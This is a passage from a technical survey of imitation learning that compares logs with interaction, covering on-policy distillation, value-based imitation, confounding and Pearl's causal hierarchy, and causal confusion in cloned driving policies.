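A log of the teacher's responses is enough to minimise the forward version, which is an average over those responses. The reverse version is an average over the student's responses, so the student has to produce some and the teacher has to score them.

Suppose a teacher solves a problem by algebra half the time, by geometry nearly as often, and writes nonsense in the remaining 1% of cases. The student is too limited to copy this and can learn only one of two policies, A or B:

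| | Algebra | Geometry | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Fine-tuning on the log favours A, even though A writes nonsense 30% of the time, because B gives very little probability to the teacher's geometric solutions. On-policy distillation favours B, which has only one method but rarely writes anything the teacher would not. If the student could copy the teacher exactly, both divergences would fall to zero and both methods would favour that copy.

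### Testing realizable and unrealizable experts

Zhang and colleagues tested on three tasks whether on-policy distillation still helps when the student can represent the expert. In Countdown, a model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1 as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1). GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. DeepScaleR is a training set of harder problems, and for this task they measured accuracy on AIME and another mathematics benchmark, MATH.

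For each task, they took a base model of between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and improved it with reinforcement learning to make an expert. They then trained the original base model, the student, to imitate the expert, either by fine-tuning on the expert's responses or by on-policy distillation. The student could represent the expert because they had the same architecture. On all three tasks, fine-tuning matched the expert's accuracy. On-policy distillation was no more accurate and learned no faster.

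The researchers also fine-tuned students on data from sources they treated as unrealizable. For Countdown they used ground-truth solutions, and for GSM8K they used responses from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model with accuracy above 95%. These students fell well short of their experts. The Countdown student also did much worse on problems with larger numbers than those in its training data. The GSM8K student trained on DeepSeek's responses lost more than 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the one that learned from the realizable expert lost at most half a point.

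These results are good evidence that the source of a log matters more than the choice between fine-tuning and distillation when the expert is realizable, but weaker evidence that interaction solves the problem when the expert is unrealizable. Zhang and colleagues did not run on-policy distillation with the same unrealizable experts, and the ground-truth solutions may also differ from a model's reasoning in other ways. In a separate experiment, they distilled two 7-billion-parameter experts into a 1.5-billion-parameter student. Its AIME accuracy rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one expert and to 27.1% with the other. The choice of expert clearly mattered, but the experiment had no fine-tuned student for comparison.

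### A limit on logs at a horizon of one

Zhang and colleagues' theoretical result gives a firmer reason to expect a gap. They treat a whole response as a single action, so H = 1 and errors cannot compound. Each question has three possible answers. The expert nearly always gives answer 1, which is correct, but the student cannot produce it. The student can produce answers 2 and 3, only one of which is correct. The expert gives that correct answer with probability 1/C and never gives the wrong one. For each question, the student must learn whether to answer 2 or 3.

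Suppose C = 100, so that 1% of the expert's demonstrations of each question give the only answer the student can learn. A hundred demonstrations of one question contain one useful example on average, but there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power 100) that they contain none. With 50 questions and 5,000 demonstrations, the student would have no useful example for about 18 questions. It would have to guess on those and would get about 9 wrong, even though the expert makes no mistakes and a perfect student policy exists.

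The general result says that, for any method using N demonstrations, there is a problem of this type on which the expected loss is at least of order:

min(1, C · log|Π| / N)

C is the largest ratio of the probability that the best student policy gives a response to the probability that the expert gives it. Like C* in the first section, it measures coverage. Under realizability, if the expert is optimal, the best student policy can be the expert's own, so C equals 1 and the difficulty disappears.

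An interactive student could find the correct answers to all 50 questions with 50 queries. For each question, it would ask for the probability of answer 2 under the expert's policy. If the probability were 1%, answer 2 would be correct, and if it were zero, answer 3 would be.

In general, the expert's probabilities help only if they agree well enough with the reward. Zhang and colleagues write the expert's signal as a multiple of the reward plus a remainder for other preferences, such as style and length. The student does well if policies that score highly on the signal can't gain much from the remainder. For example, suppose responses are points on a plane, the expert's are centred on (−2, 2), and any point with a vertical coordinate of at least 0 earns a reward of 1. A student whose responses must be centred on the vertical axis gets closest to the expert at (0, 2) and scores 0.977. A student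 confined to the upward diagonal through the origin gets closest at (0, 0) and scores 0.5. Neither student can match the expert, but the diagonal one gives up much of its reward to get as close as it can.

### Learning the expert's values

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, found an advantage for interaction even though their expert supplies only actions. Their learner needs a class of functions that contains the expert's *value function* Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the expert's policy. The learner does not need to represent the policy itself.

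Values can be much simpler than policies. Suppose an instructor passes traffic cones on the left or the right according to some complicated habit, and both sides are equally safe. To copy the policy, a learner has to represent the habit. To represent the values, it only has to rate both sides equally. The handover argument behind DAgger's guarantee shows why this is enough. Each one-step move of the handover changes the total reward by the difference in value between the expert's action and the learner's, and these changes add up to:

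J(expert) − J(π) = Σ E[Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, π's action)]

The sum runs over the steps of the episode, and the states come from the learner's own episodes. The learner has no access to Q or to rewards. But if no candidate for Q assigns much higher values to the expert's actions than to the learner's in those states, the true Q doesn't either, and the learner's policy must be nearly as good as the expert's.

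The algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation), builds such a policy one time step at a time. To train the policy for step 10, it runs the finished policies for steps 1 to 9 many times and asks the expert for an action in each state it reaches. The policy for step 10 starts by choosing actions at random. The algorithm then finds the candidate value function that rates the expert's actions furthest above the current policy's, and shifts the policy's probability towards the actions that this candidate rates highly. It repeats these two operations many times, averages the resulting policies and moves on to step 11. Working in this order keeps the states at step 10 the same while the algorithm trains that step, because they depend only on earlier decisions.

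The number of expert queries depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, not on the size of any policy class. The proven number is still high because it grows with H⁵, and halving the tolerated loss multiplies it by 16. A variant reduces the growth to H³ and the multiplier to 4, but doesn't improve the bound on the number of episodes the learner must run. When the expert's policy is easy to represent, cloning has a much better guarantee.

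Viano and colleagues also prove two limits on learning from a log when the learner can represent only the values. In one family of two-step problems, two candidate value functions cover every case, but any method that learns from the log still needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states divided by the tolerated loss.

The other limit holds however much data the log contains, but only for methods that derive their policy from the candidate value functions. An example with three states shows it. Suppose going left and going right are equally good at the start, but the expert always goes left, so the log doesn't show what to do on the right. A policy based on values goes right half the time. If it then has to guess between a good action and a bad one, it fails in a quarter of all episodes, which matches the loss of 1/4 in the theorem. Asking the expert once what to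 do on the right would solve the problem, and so would plain cloning, which would always go left. The theorem therefore describes a weakness of certain methods and doesn't show that the log lacks the information needed to do well.

The researchers tested OVI on four standard control tasks, using trained experts with two layers of 64 neurons and learners with two layers of between 2 and 64 neurons each. The interactive methods had 10 rounds of labelling, the others had 10 expert episodes, and every run was repeated with 50 random seeds. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 neurons per layer but got worse as the network shrank. OVI performed best across the range of sizes and still did well with 2 neurons per layer. SPOIL, which learns values from a log, generally deteriorated faster than OVI. Since DAgger is interactive and SPOIL uses values, neither feature alone accounts for OVI's results.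 The experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all time steps, which the theorem does not cover.

### Better states or richer answers?

An interactive learner can differ from a cloned one in the states where the expert helps it and in the kind of help it gets. Foster and colleagues give examples that separate these two differences. In one, the expert's first action is random and follows a complicated pattern, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner with a log has to learn the pattern, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from ordinary action labels. The gain therefore comes entirely from the choice of states in which the expert gives labels.

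In another example, the expert can also supply the value of every action. A learner that gets these values in the states it visits itself succeeds after a few episodes. Adding the values to the expert's log doesn't help, and neither does asking the expert only for actions in the learner's states. Since the values and the interaction help only when combined, it makes no sense to attribute a share of the improvement to each.

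For the question with three possible answers, by contrast, the whole gain comes from seeing the expert's probabilities instead of a single sampled answer. The horizon is one, so the student has no influence on which question comes next, and a live answer from the expert would be another random draw from the distribution that produced the log. If the log gave the expert's probabilities for all three answers, one entry per question would be enough.

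In the table below, "slow" means that the amount of data needed grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy:

| Example | Log of actions | Log with richer answers | Interaction, actions only | Interaction, richer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated first step, easy correction | Slow | Not examined | Fast | Fast |
| Complicated policy, values available | Slow | Slow | Slow | Fast |
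| One question, three possible answers | Slow | Fast | Slow | Fast |
| Learner can represent only the values (OVI) | Slow | Not examined | Fast | Fast |

The most useful states to ask about may be ones that neither the expert nor an ordinary interactive learner would visit. Foster and colleagues describe a problem in which a learner can identify the expert's policy almost at once by deliberately going to a special state and asking one question there. The expert never visits that state, and nothing in DAgger directs the learner to it.

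Hybrid methods collect the expert's actions on both the learner's episodes and the expert's own. Viano and colleagues analyse a version of OVI that does this. It succeeds if the learner can represent either the expert's values or the values of all the policies the learner produces, and nobody has to know in advance which condition holds.

Nobody could list the expert's probabilities for every possible response from a language model, so someone has to choose which responses to score. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee shows that this choice can be made without any back-and-forth. In the procedure they analyse, the base model writes N responses before training starts, and the expert scores them all. The algorithm then reweights the scores to estimate how well each candidate policy would do. Johnson and colleagues would count this as a single batch, K = 1. Once saved, the scored responses are an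 ordinary log, except that they record the student's outputs instead of the expert's. The method relies on the base model already writing good responses fairly often. If only one in every 10,000 attempts were good, the batch would need tens of thousands of responses, while a student that improved and then sampled again might need far fewer.

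## Can a log show what an action causes?

The logs in the last two sections fell short because they lacked some data, such as recoveries near the kerb. A learner can also draw wrong conclusions about actions that a log contains thousands of times when the people in the log acted on information that nobody recorded.

### Seeing a shot and ordering a shot

Schulte and Poupart use an example from ice hockey to explain the problem. A coach studies match records to find out whether players close to the goal should shoot. Each player knows whether he is injured, but the records don't show injuries.

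With invented numbers, the example works like this. Half the players are healthy. Healthy players shoot on 80% of their chances and score with 50% of their shots. Injured players shoot on 20% of their chances and score with 10% of their shots. A thousand chances then produce:

| | Chances | Shots | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy players | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| Injured players | 500 | 100 | 10 |
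| All players | 1,000 | 500 | 210 |

The coach sees only the bottom row, in which 42% of shots lead to goals. If he ordered players to shoot on chances picked at random, half the shots would come from injured players and only 30% of all shots would go in. If a pass leads to a goal 35% of the time, whoever makes it, a coach who trusts the 42% will tell everyone to shoot, and the team will score less.

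Health is a *confounder* here, an unrecorded common cause of an action and its outcome. To keep the two figures apart, researchers write P(goal | shot) for the probability of a goal given that one sees a shot, and P(goal | do(shot)) for the probability given that someone sets the action from outside. A causal model gives these expressions an exact meaning. It contains a mechanism for each variable, which determines the variable's value from its causes. To work out the effect of an intervention, one replaces the mechanism behind the action with a fixed value and leaves all the others alone. In the hockey example, the order to shoot replaces the player's own decision, while the share of healthy players and their scoring rates stay the same:

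P(goal | shot) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

P(goal | do(shot)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

Only the weights differ. Healthy players get a weight of 0.8 when the player chose to take the shot, because that choice is evidence that he is healthy. When the coach ordered the shot, they get their ordinary share of 0.5, because the order is no evidence of health.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an even simpler case. Someone rolls two dice and reports their sum and difference. If the sum is 2, the difference must be 0, because both dice show 1. But if the person reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the chance that the difference is 0 stays at one in six.

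### A second league with the same log

A longer log would not help the coach, because it would only measure the 42% more precisely. Imagine a second league in which nobody is ever injured, and players shoot on half their chances, chosen at random, and score with 42% of their shots. In both leagues, 50% of the entries in the log show no shot, 21% show a goal and 29% show a miss. Any given log is as likely in one league as in the other, so no statistical method can tell the leagues apart from their logs. Yet ordering a shot leads to a goal 30% of the time in the first league and 42% in the second.

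A few hundred shots ordered at random would be enough to tell the leagues apart, so interaction passes the first section's test of information here.

The log still limits what the effect of an action could be. Players shot and scored on 21% of all chances, and didn't shoot on half of them. Ordering players to shoot every time would bring a goal on 21% of chances if all the unused chances would have ended in misses, and on 71% if all would have ended in goals. The true figure must lie between these limits, so if passing led to a goal 75% of the time, the coach could choose passing without an experiment. Schulte and Poupart describe an algorithm by Zhang and Bareinboim that computes such intervals from a confounded log and gives them to an interactive learner. The learner tries the policies with the highest value still possible, and it needs less exploration because of the intervals.

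### Pearl's hierarchy

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. *Association* concerns what to expect after seeing something, *intervention* concerns what would happen if one did something, and *counterfactuals* concern what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate all three with an imaginary drug.

A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. High blood pressure occurs in 95% of resistant patients and in nobody else. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills everyone else who does. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. The rates of survival are:

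| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose doctors decided | 74% | 32% |
| All patients, if an official decided for everyone | 25% | 40% |

The log makes the drug look very helpful, although fewer patients would survive if everyone received it than if nobody did. The doctors' policy beats both, with 44% of patients surviving overall. A learner that copied the doctors' decisions and could see blood pressure would also achieve 44% survival. If a learner mistook the first row for the effect of the drug and treated everyone, survival would drop to 25%.

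A third-level question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug. In the model, the answer is about 2%. No experiment can sample this directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Bareinboim and colleagues then ask whether complete knowledge of one level could answer every question at the next. They say that a level *collapses* in a given world if every causal model that matches the world at the lower level also matches it at the higher one. They prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that a world drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having a collapse.

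The exceptions concern only counterfactuals. For example, if a fair coin sets one variable and a second always copies the first, experiments settle every counterfactual about the pair. Associations alone never settle the effects of interventions, because for any world there is a second with the same associations and different effects. If the variables in the first world are related, the second can be one in which a hidden cause sets them all and none affects another.

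If the variables are unrelated in the log, the second world needs an effect that the log doesn't show. In one of the paper's examples, treatment and recovery look like two independent coin tosses. The treatment may do nothing, or there may be four equally common types of patient. The first type gets the treatment and recovers, the second gets it and doesn't recover, and the third recovers without it. The treatment makes no difference to these three. The fourth type doesn't get the treatment and doesn't recover, but would recover with it. Treating everyone would then raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. A learner therefore can't conclude from a lack of correlation that an action has no effect.

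### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that can work out every causal effect from associations alone, whatever the amount of data or computing power, but it still allows answers to some individual questions. Combining the hockey log with an experiment can even answer a counterfactual question, such as how often the players who held back would have scored if they had shot. In the log, players shot on 50 of every 100 chances and scored 21 goals. In the experiment, everyone had to shoot, and they scored 30 goals per 100 chances. The other 9 goals must come from the 50 chances on which players would have held back, so they would have scored on 18% of those chances. This assumes that being ordered to shoot doesn't change how well a player shoots.

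A learner can also bring in assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. Bareinboim (2025) treats the existence of an answer as depending on the question, the assumptions and the data together. If the coach knew that nobody in his league was ever injured and that nothing else affected both shooting and scoring, the 42% in his log would be the causal effect.

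Under the theorem, the level of data depends on how someone set the variables, not on whether the data are live or recorded. A log of shots that a coach ordered at random therefore still contains second-level information.

### When the actor and the learner see the same things

The coach's problem disappears if the learner is the player. He knows when he is healthy, and on those occasions half his shots go in, whether he chose to shoot or the coach told him to. Schulte and Poupart state the general rule. Let X be what the learner observes before action A, and Y the outcome. If X includes every direct cause of the action, then:

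P(Y | X, A = a) = P(Y | X, do(A = a))

Once the learner has accounted for everything that influenced the choice of action, the choice carries no further information about hidden conditions, so any remaining link between the action and the outcome must be an effect of the action.

Schulte and Poupart call two policies *observation-equivalent* if they rely on the same observations. An agent that learns from its own exploration satisfies this condition, because it learns from the same inputs that guided its choices. Random exploration still satisfies the condition, since a random choice has no causes in common with the outcome. A replay buffer of experience from the agent's older policies does too, because those policies used the same inputs. Schulte and Poupart prove that, under this condition, the ordinary conditional probabilities of rewards and next states are causal, and so are the values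 that the agent calculates from them.

They present this as a reason why online learning is causal, but the argument depends on the learner seeing the information that guided the actions, and some logs provide that too. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, started with records of games between masters. Because the board shows the whole state of the game, the program could see what the masters saw. According to Schulte and Poupart, conditional probabilities can be misleading only if the learner works from a log, evaluates a different policy from the one in the log, and can't see everything that guided the recorded actions. For the same reason, a complete record of how a learner chose its actions doesn't make these probabilities misleading, as a later section explains. But an imitator that sees everything the demonstrator saw can still rely on the wrong cue, as the next section discusses.

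### Logs that can answer causal questions

The simplest remedy is to record the confounder. If the log had a column for health, the coach could calculate the scoring rate for each group and average the two rates, weighted by each group's share of all players, which gives 30%.

The log doesn't need to contain every cause of the outcome. In the drug example, natural resistance strongly affects survival and nobody can see it, but the doctors looked only at blood pressure. If the log includes blood pressure, a learner can see that treated patients with high blood pressure always survived, and that about 1.6% of treated patients with normal blood pressure did. High blood pressure occurs in 23.75% of all patients, so the survival rate if everyone took the drug would be:

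0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

This is the correct answer, and the learner can reach it without knowing who is resistant, but the log must have coverage. If the doctors had never given the drug to anyone with normal blood pressure, the log would contain no evidence about the drug's effect on those patients.

The randomised logs in the first section solve the problem even if they contain no information about the patients or players, because they record interventions. The actions don't have to be equally likely if the log includes their probabilities. Suppose a coach used a lottery to decide who shot, with probability 0.8 for healthy players and 0.2 for injured players, and recorded these probabilities but not the players' health. The totals would be the same as in the first table, and 42% of shots would still go in. But a learner can now divide each goal by the probability of the shot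 that produced it. The 200 goals from shots with probability 0.8 count as 200/0.8 = 250, and the 10 from shots with probability 0.2 count as 10/0.2 = 50, for a total of 300 goals per 1,000 chances, or 30%.

If nobody randomised the action, an *instrument* may still help. An instrument is something that changes the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. For example, the team's owner might toss a coin before each match and, on heads, pay players a bonus for every shot. On ordinary nights, players take 50 shots and score 21 goals per 100 chances, as before. On bonus nights, healthy players shoot on 90% of their chances and injured players on 50%, which makes 70 shots and 25 goals per 100 chances. The bonus adds 20 shots and 4 goals, so 20% of the extra shots went in.

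The learner can work this out from bonuses, shots and goals alone. But the 20% applies only to the chances on which the bonus changed a player's mind, and most of these belonged to injured players. If the coach ordered shots at random, the result would be 30%. The calculation assumes that the bonus never makes anyone shoot less often and doesn't affect their aim.

Bareinboim and colleagues also mention methods that infer parts of the causal structure from associations by assuming that effects don't cancel exactly. That assumption rules out the world with four types of patient, in which the benefit of the treatment and the choice of who gets it cancel exactly. It would not help the coach, because neither hockey league depends on an exact cancellation.

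### When interaction is not enough

An interactive learner finds out the effects of the variables it can set. The coach can order a player to shoot, but he can't make an injured player healthy. If the injured players also tend to be older, he won't learn whether injury or age lowers their scoring rate, however many shots he orders.

The learner's own choices can be confounded too. Schulte and Poupart discuss an example from Bareinboim in which a gambler's choices depend on how drunk he is. If he doesn't notice this, and drink also makes him play worse, his record will make risky bets look worse than they are for a sober player. He could treat his own intentions as evidence that he is drunk, and reconsider when he suddenly wants to make a risky bet. He could also choose his bets by tossing a coin, so that they no longer depend on how drunk he is.

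Schulte and Poupart think this problem is unlikely in software, because a program's interface defines its inputs and therefore the causes of its outputs. That is reasonable for a program that acts alone, but less certain for a robot whose human supervisors sometimes take over the controls, as in one of the replay buffers in the first section. A supervisor may step in because of something the robot's camera missed, and the robot's own experience would then contain an action with an unrecorded cause.

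Even an unconfounded interactive learner can't answer every question about the past from conditional probabilities. In Schulte and Poupart's version of the hockey example, a healthy player close to the goal scores only if the goalkeeper is injured, which is true half the time. Suppose he passes, and his team scores a moment later. The goalkeeper must have been injured, so the player would have scored if he had shot instead. Before the goal, the probability that a shot would score was 1/2, and in hindsight it is 1. The learner needs a causal model that connects both moments to the same goalkeeper to infer this. Schulte and Poupart cite experiments by Sun and colleagues in which a learner used such hindsight to generate extra training examples and found a good policy sooner.

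### Learning how to experiment from a log

A log can also contain examples of people running experiments. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an agent could learn from such examples how to investigate a system it had never seen.

Each episode had five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The connections, their strengths and the amount of noise changed between episodes. For the first five steps, the agent could set any variable to 4 or −4 and see the values of all five before and after. It then had to make a specified variable as large as possible. The training log came from an expert program that set each variable once, worked out the connections, and took the best action. The agent learned by behaviour cloning and never acted during training.

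In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through shared causes. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and the agent had to make E as large as possible. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so its design did not imply that D could affect E in the same way as A could affect B.

The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with those of four simpler rules. One rule repeated whichever intervention had produced the highest value of the target variable. Another took the intervention that had changed the target most, and reversed it if the target had gone down. The other two relied on correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than any of these rules did, so the agent was probably using what it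 had learned about the causal connections.

The agent's success depended on being able to intervene during the test. The researchers trained and tested other agents with no experimental phase, or with one in which they could only watch the variables change naturally. The agents that watched did better than those with no experimental phase, but both groups did much worse than the agent that could intervene. The agent could learn a method of investigation from the log, but the log couldn't contain the connections in a system the agent hadn't yet encountered.

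The agents also needed varied examples. The original log drew on 1,277 possible patterns of connection. With 428 patterns, the agents still had some success on new ones, but less than before. With 195, they did poorly and showed signs of overfitting. Another test used ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode. The agents learned to experiment on the relevant five, even when they had never seen that combination in training.

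In a harder task, set in a simulated room, the agent earned a reward by picking the object that was unique in one property (colour, shape or texture). It was not told which property counted in each episode, but it could first use a magic wand to change objects and test its guesses. Agents learned this task much better if they also had to predict written explanations of the results, such as a statement that shape was the correct property.

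Explanations could even resolve confounding. In one set of training episodes, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the actions and rewards were equally consistent with choosing by any of the three. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about colour or texture chose by those properties. The explanations supplied information that was missing from the rest of the log, much as a column for health would in the hockey records.

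Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They described the object task in words and gave the model four worked examples, in which the correct property was always one of the same two. The model could solve cases where the third property was correct, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It did far worse on texture when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer. The expert always tested texture last, so these examples never showed it testing texture.

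The researchers present their results as a partial reply to Pearl, who argued in 2018 that a system that only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association. They respond that passively received data can be interventional. The results in a scientific paper come from interventions even for someone who only reads it, and the text that language models learn from includes many such reports. The researchers' findings are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agents had interventional (second-level) data both in training and in the test.

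The experiments used small systems without feedback loops and offered few possible interventions. The expert's behaviour also helped an imitator, because the expert learned what it needed through its own experiments, which the log recorded in full. If the expert had known the connections in advance, it could have skipped those experiments, and the log would have contained the right actions without the evidence for them. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies than passive training alone.

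Their tests show that the agents needed the results of interventions on each new system. They don't show that the agents had to carry out those interventions themselves, because no agent in the study received a record of someone else's experiments on the test system. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Ke and colleagues in which a similar network inferred causal structures from observational and interventional data it had not collected, which suggests that a record might have been enough.

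## Why can an imitator that sees more do worse?

Imitators sometimes perform worse when they receive more information, even if it is accurate. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two policies that learn to drive from the same log. One receives pictures of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same pictures with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the policy that can't see the dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the policy that can see it learns to brake only when the light is on.

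Suppose, using invented numbers, that the camera takes ten pictures a second and the light shows whether the driver was braking a tenth of a second earlier. In 1,000 pictures, the driver starts braking five times and stops five times. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in 990 pictures, missing only the ten changes. A policy that watches for pedestrians and misjudges 2% of the pictures matches the driver in only 980. Testing on held-back records would also favour the policy that follows the light, since the light works the same way there. But on the road, that policy starts with the light off, so it never brakes.

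In the notation of the last section, P(brake | light on) is close to 1 in the log, while P(brake | do(light on)) is only the driver's usual rate of braking. If a mechanic wired the bulb to a separate switch and turned it on, the driver would brake no more often than before. The imitator mistakes an effect of the expert's actions for their cause. De Haan and colleagues called this type of failure *causal confusion* in the first version of their paper and *causal misidentification* in a later one.

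### Showing the imitator the previous action

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley; Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, but only one could see the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, that policy received the action as an extra input, while the other received random noise. In the Atari games, it saw the action as a digit on the screen, while the other saw the ordinary screen.

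All the policies had almost no error on records held back from training. The scores of policies without the cue approached the expert's as the log grew, while policies with the cue either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed to catch up, even with logs of up to 5,000 examples in MountainCar and 800,000 in Pong. In Pong, the policy with the cue predicted the expert's actions better than the policy without it, but played worse.

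The extra information does not have to be artificial. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where one driving policy also received the car's recent path:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back records (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
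| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

A car's recent path is useful to a driver, but it also shows what the driver was just doing.

### Choosing among candidate causes

The remedy proposed by de Haan and colleagues starts from a list of possible causes. Each of the n variables in a state either influences the expert or doesn't, which gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. MountainCar with the added cue has three variables and therefore eight graphs. For Pong, the researchers compressed each screen into 30 numbers, which gives over a billion graphs.

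They trained a single network to cover all the graphs. For each training example, the algorithm picks a graph at random, sets the variables that the graph excludes to zero, and passes the result to the network along with the graph. After training, the network acts as the policy for whichever graph it is given. This stage uses only the expert's log. The algorithm then chooses a graph in one of two ways.

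If an expert is available, the algorithm runs a mixture of the candidate policies and finds the states where they disagree most. The expert names the right action in those states, and graphs whose policies agree with the answers become more probable. In the driving example, these states would soon include an empty road with the brake light on, where policies that follow the light would brake and the expert would not.

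If there is no expert to ask, the algorithm can run candidate policies for whole episodes and compare their total rewards. It can't try a billion graphs, so it uses linear regression to estimate a weight for each variable from those rewards. A few dozen episodes can then indicate which variables help and which do harm.

In MountainCar, where the car loses one point for every step it takes to get out, the method scored −137 after 30 trial episodes and −140 after 20 expert queries. It identified the true causes in both MountainCar and Hopper. DAgger, trained with the misleading cue, needed hundreds of queries to do about as well in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. GAIL, which trains a policy until its episodes resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes in Hopper, while the method needed tens of trial episodes.

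In the Atari games, trial runs raised the policy with the cue to the level of the policy without it in Pong and UpNDown, and improved it in Enduro. Expert queries didn't help in these games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

The method also needs variables that separate causes from misleading cues. When the researchers replaced each of MountainCar's three variables with a mixture of all three, the scores fell to −145 with trial runs and −165 with queries.

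De Haan and colleagues also checked whether a standard statistical test could find the causes from the log alone. The test checks whether a variable gives any information about the expert's action beyond what the previous state and action give. In MountainCar, the two true causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the misleading cue added 0.027. The test would therefore have rejected the true causes. These are the car's position and velocity, which follow exactly from its previous state and action, so they give no new information once those are known. The researchers conclude that the learner has to intervene.

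### Is it a causal problem?

Spencer and colleagues agree that policies fail in this way, but they consider the failure another case of covariate shift. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder because they influence the brake light and the driver's next action. Spencer and colleagues reply that the log records them, so they are not a hidden common cause. If the state s contains everything the driver reacts to, then P(a | s) = P(a | do(s)), and we can learn from the log how the driver would respond to any state it covers.

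At each of the ten changes in the driving log, the light doesn't match what the driver does. It is still off when a pedestrian steps out and he brakes, and still on when the road clears and he stops braking. A learner with enough of these pictures, and a network able to fit them all, would have to use the road and ignore the light. A learner with few of them, or with a limited network, can get a low average error while making most of its mistakes at the changes. When the policy drives, its own actions control the light, so one mistake leads to the next.

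Spencer and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of cloned policies on seven control tasks. The score hardly changed on five of them. In MountainCar, for example, it was −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it. The score fell from 3,353 to 2,920 on Ant and from 5,349 to 4,451 on Walker2d, but scores on both tasks varied widely. The MountainCar policies learned from 25 expert episodes of about 100 steps each, which is within the range of log sizes that de Haan and colleagues used. The amount of data alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the two papers' results differ. Spencer and colleagues attribute such differences to better optimisation and different types of model.

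They divide imitation problems into three regimes according to the two conditions discussed earlier, realizability and whether the expert visits the learner's states. In the table, C is the largest ratio of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does, and u is again the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards:

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit all the learner's states? | Bound on cloning's extra cost | What the learner needs |
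|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Approaches 0 | A larger log |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, so C is finite | The smaller of HCuε and H²ε | The log and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No, so C is infinite | H²ε | An interactive expert |

With H = 100, ε = 0.01, u = 1 and C = 10, the bound in the Goldilocks regime is 10 steps. ALICE, their method for reweighting the log using a simulator, reduces the bound to 1 step if the weights are exact, and to 2 if the average error in the weights is 0.01. In the driving example, the simulator would show the policy driving towards pedestrians with the light off. ALICE would then give more weight to the few recorded moments when the driver started to brake, and the policy could keep the dashboard in view. Spencer and colleagues prove that this works but don't show it experimentally, because cloning did so well on their benchmarks that there was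 little error left to correct.

### What would separate the two diagnoses?

Both accounts predict that hiding the cue should help, and that expert labels in the learner's own states should too, so neither result can distinguish between them. A better test would leave the cue in place and enlarge the log and the network. If Spencer and colleagues are right, the gap between policies with and without the cue should close, provided that the log contains every relevant combination of cue and circumstances. Researchers could also measure a cloned policy's errors separately at the moments when the expert changes action. If the errors are concentrated there, the policy could have a low average error rate and still drive badly. If reweighting the log fixed the problem, solving it would not require identifying which variables were causes.

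The evidence is mixed. In some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, policies with the cue caught up as the log grew, which fits Spencer and colleagues' explanation. In others, they still lagged even with the largest log, but a limited network or poor training could also account for that. The MountainCar results support Spencer and colleagues' explanation, though the two groups used different experts and training procedures.

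If the gap persisted no matter how much data and capacity the learner had, two explanations would remain. Either the log lacks coverage because it never shows the light on while the road is clear, or the expert acted on something the log doesn't record. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden confounder of this second kind makes cloning fail even with unlimited data.

### The prize and the frog

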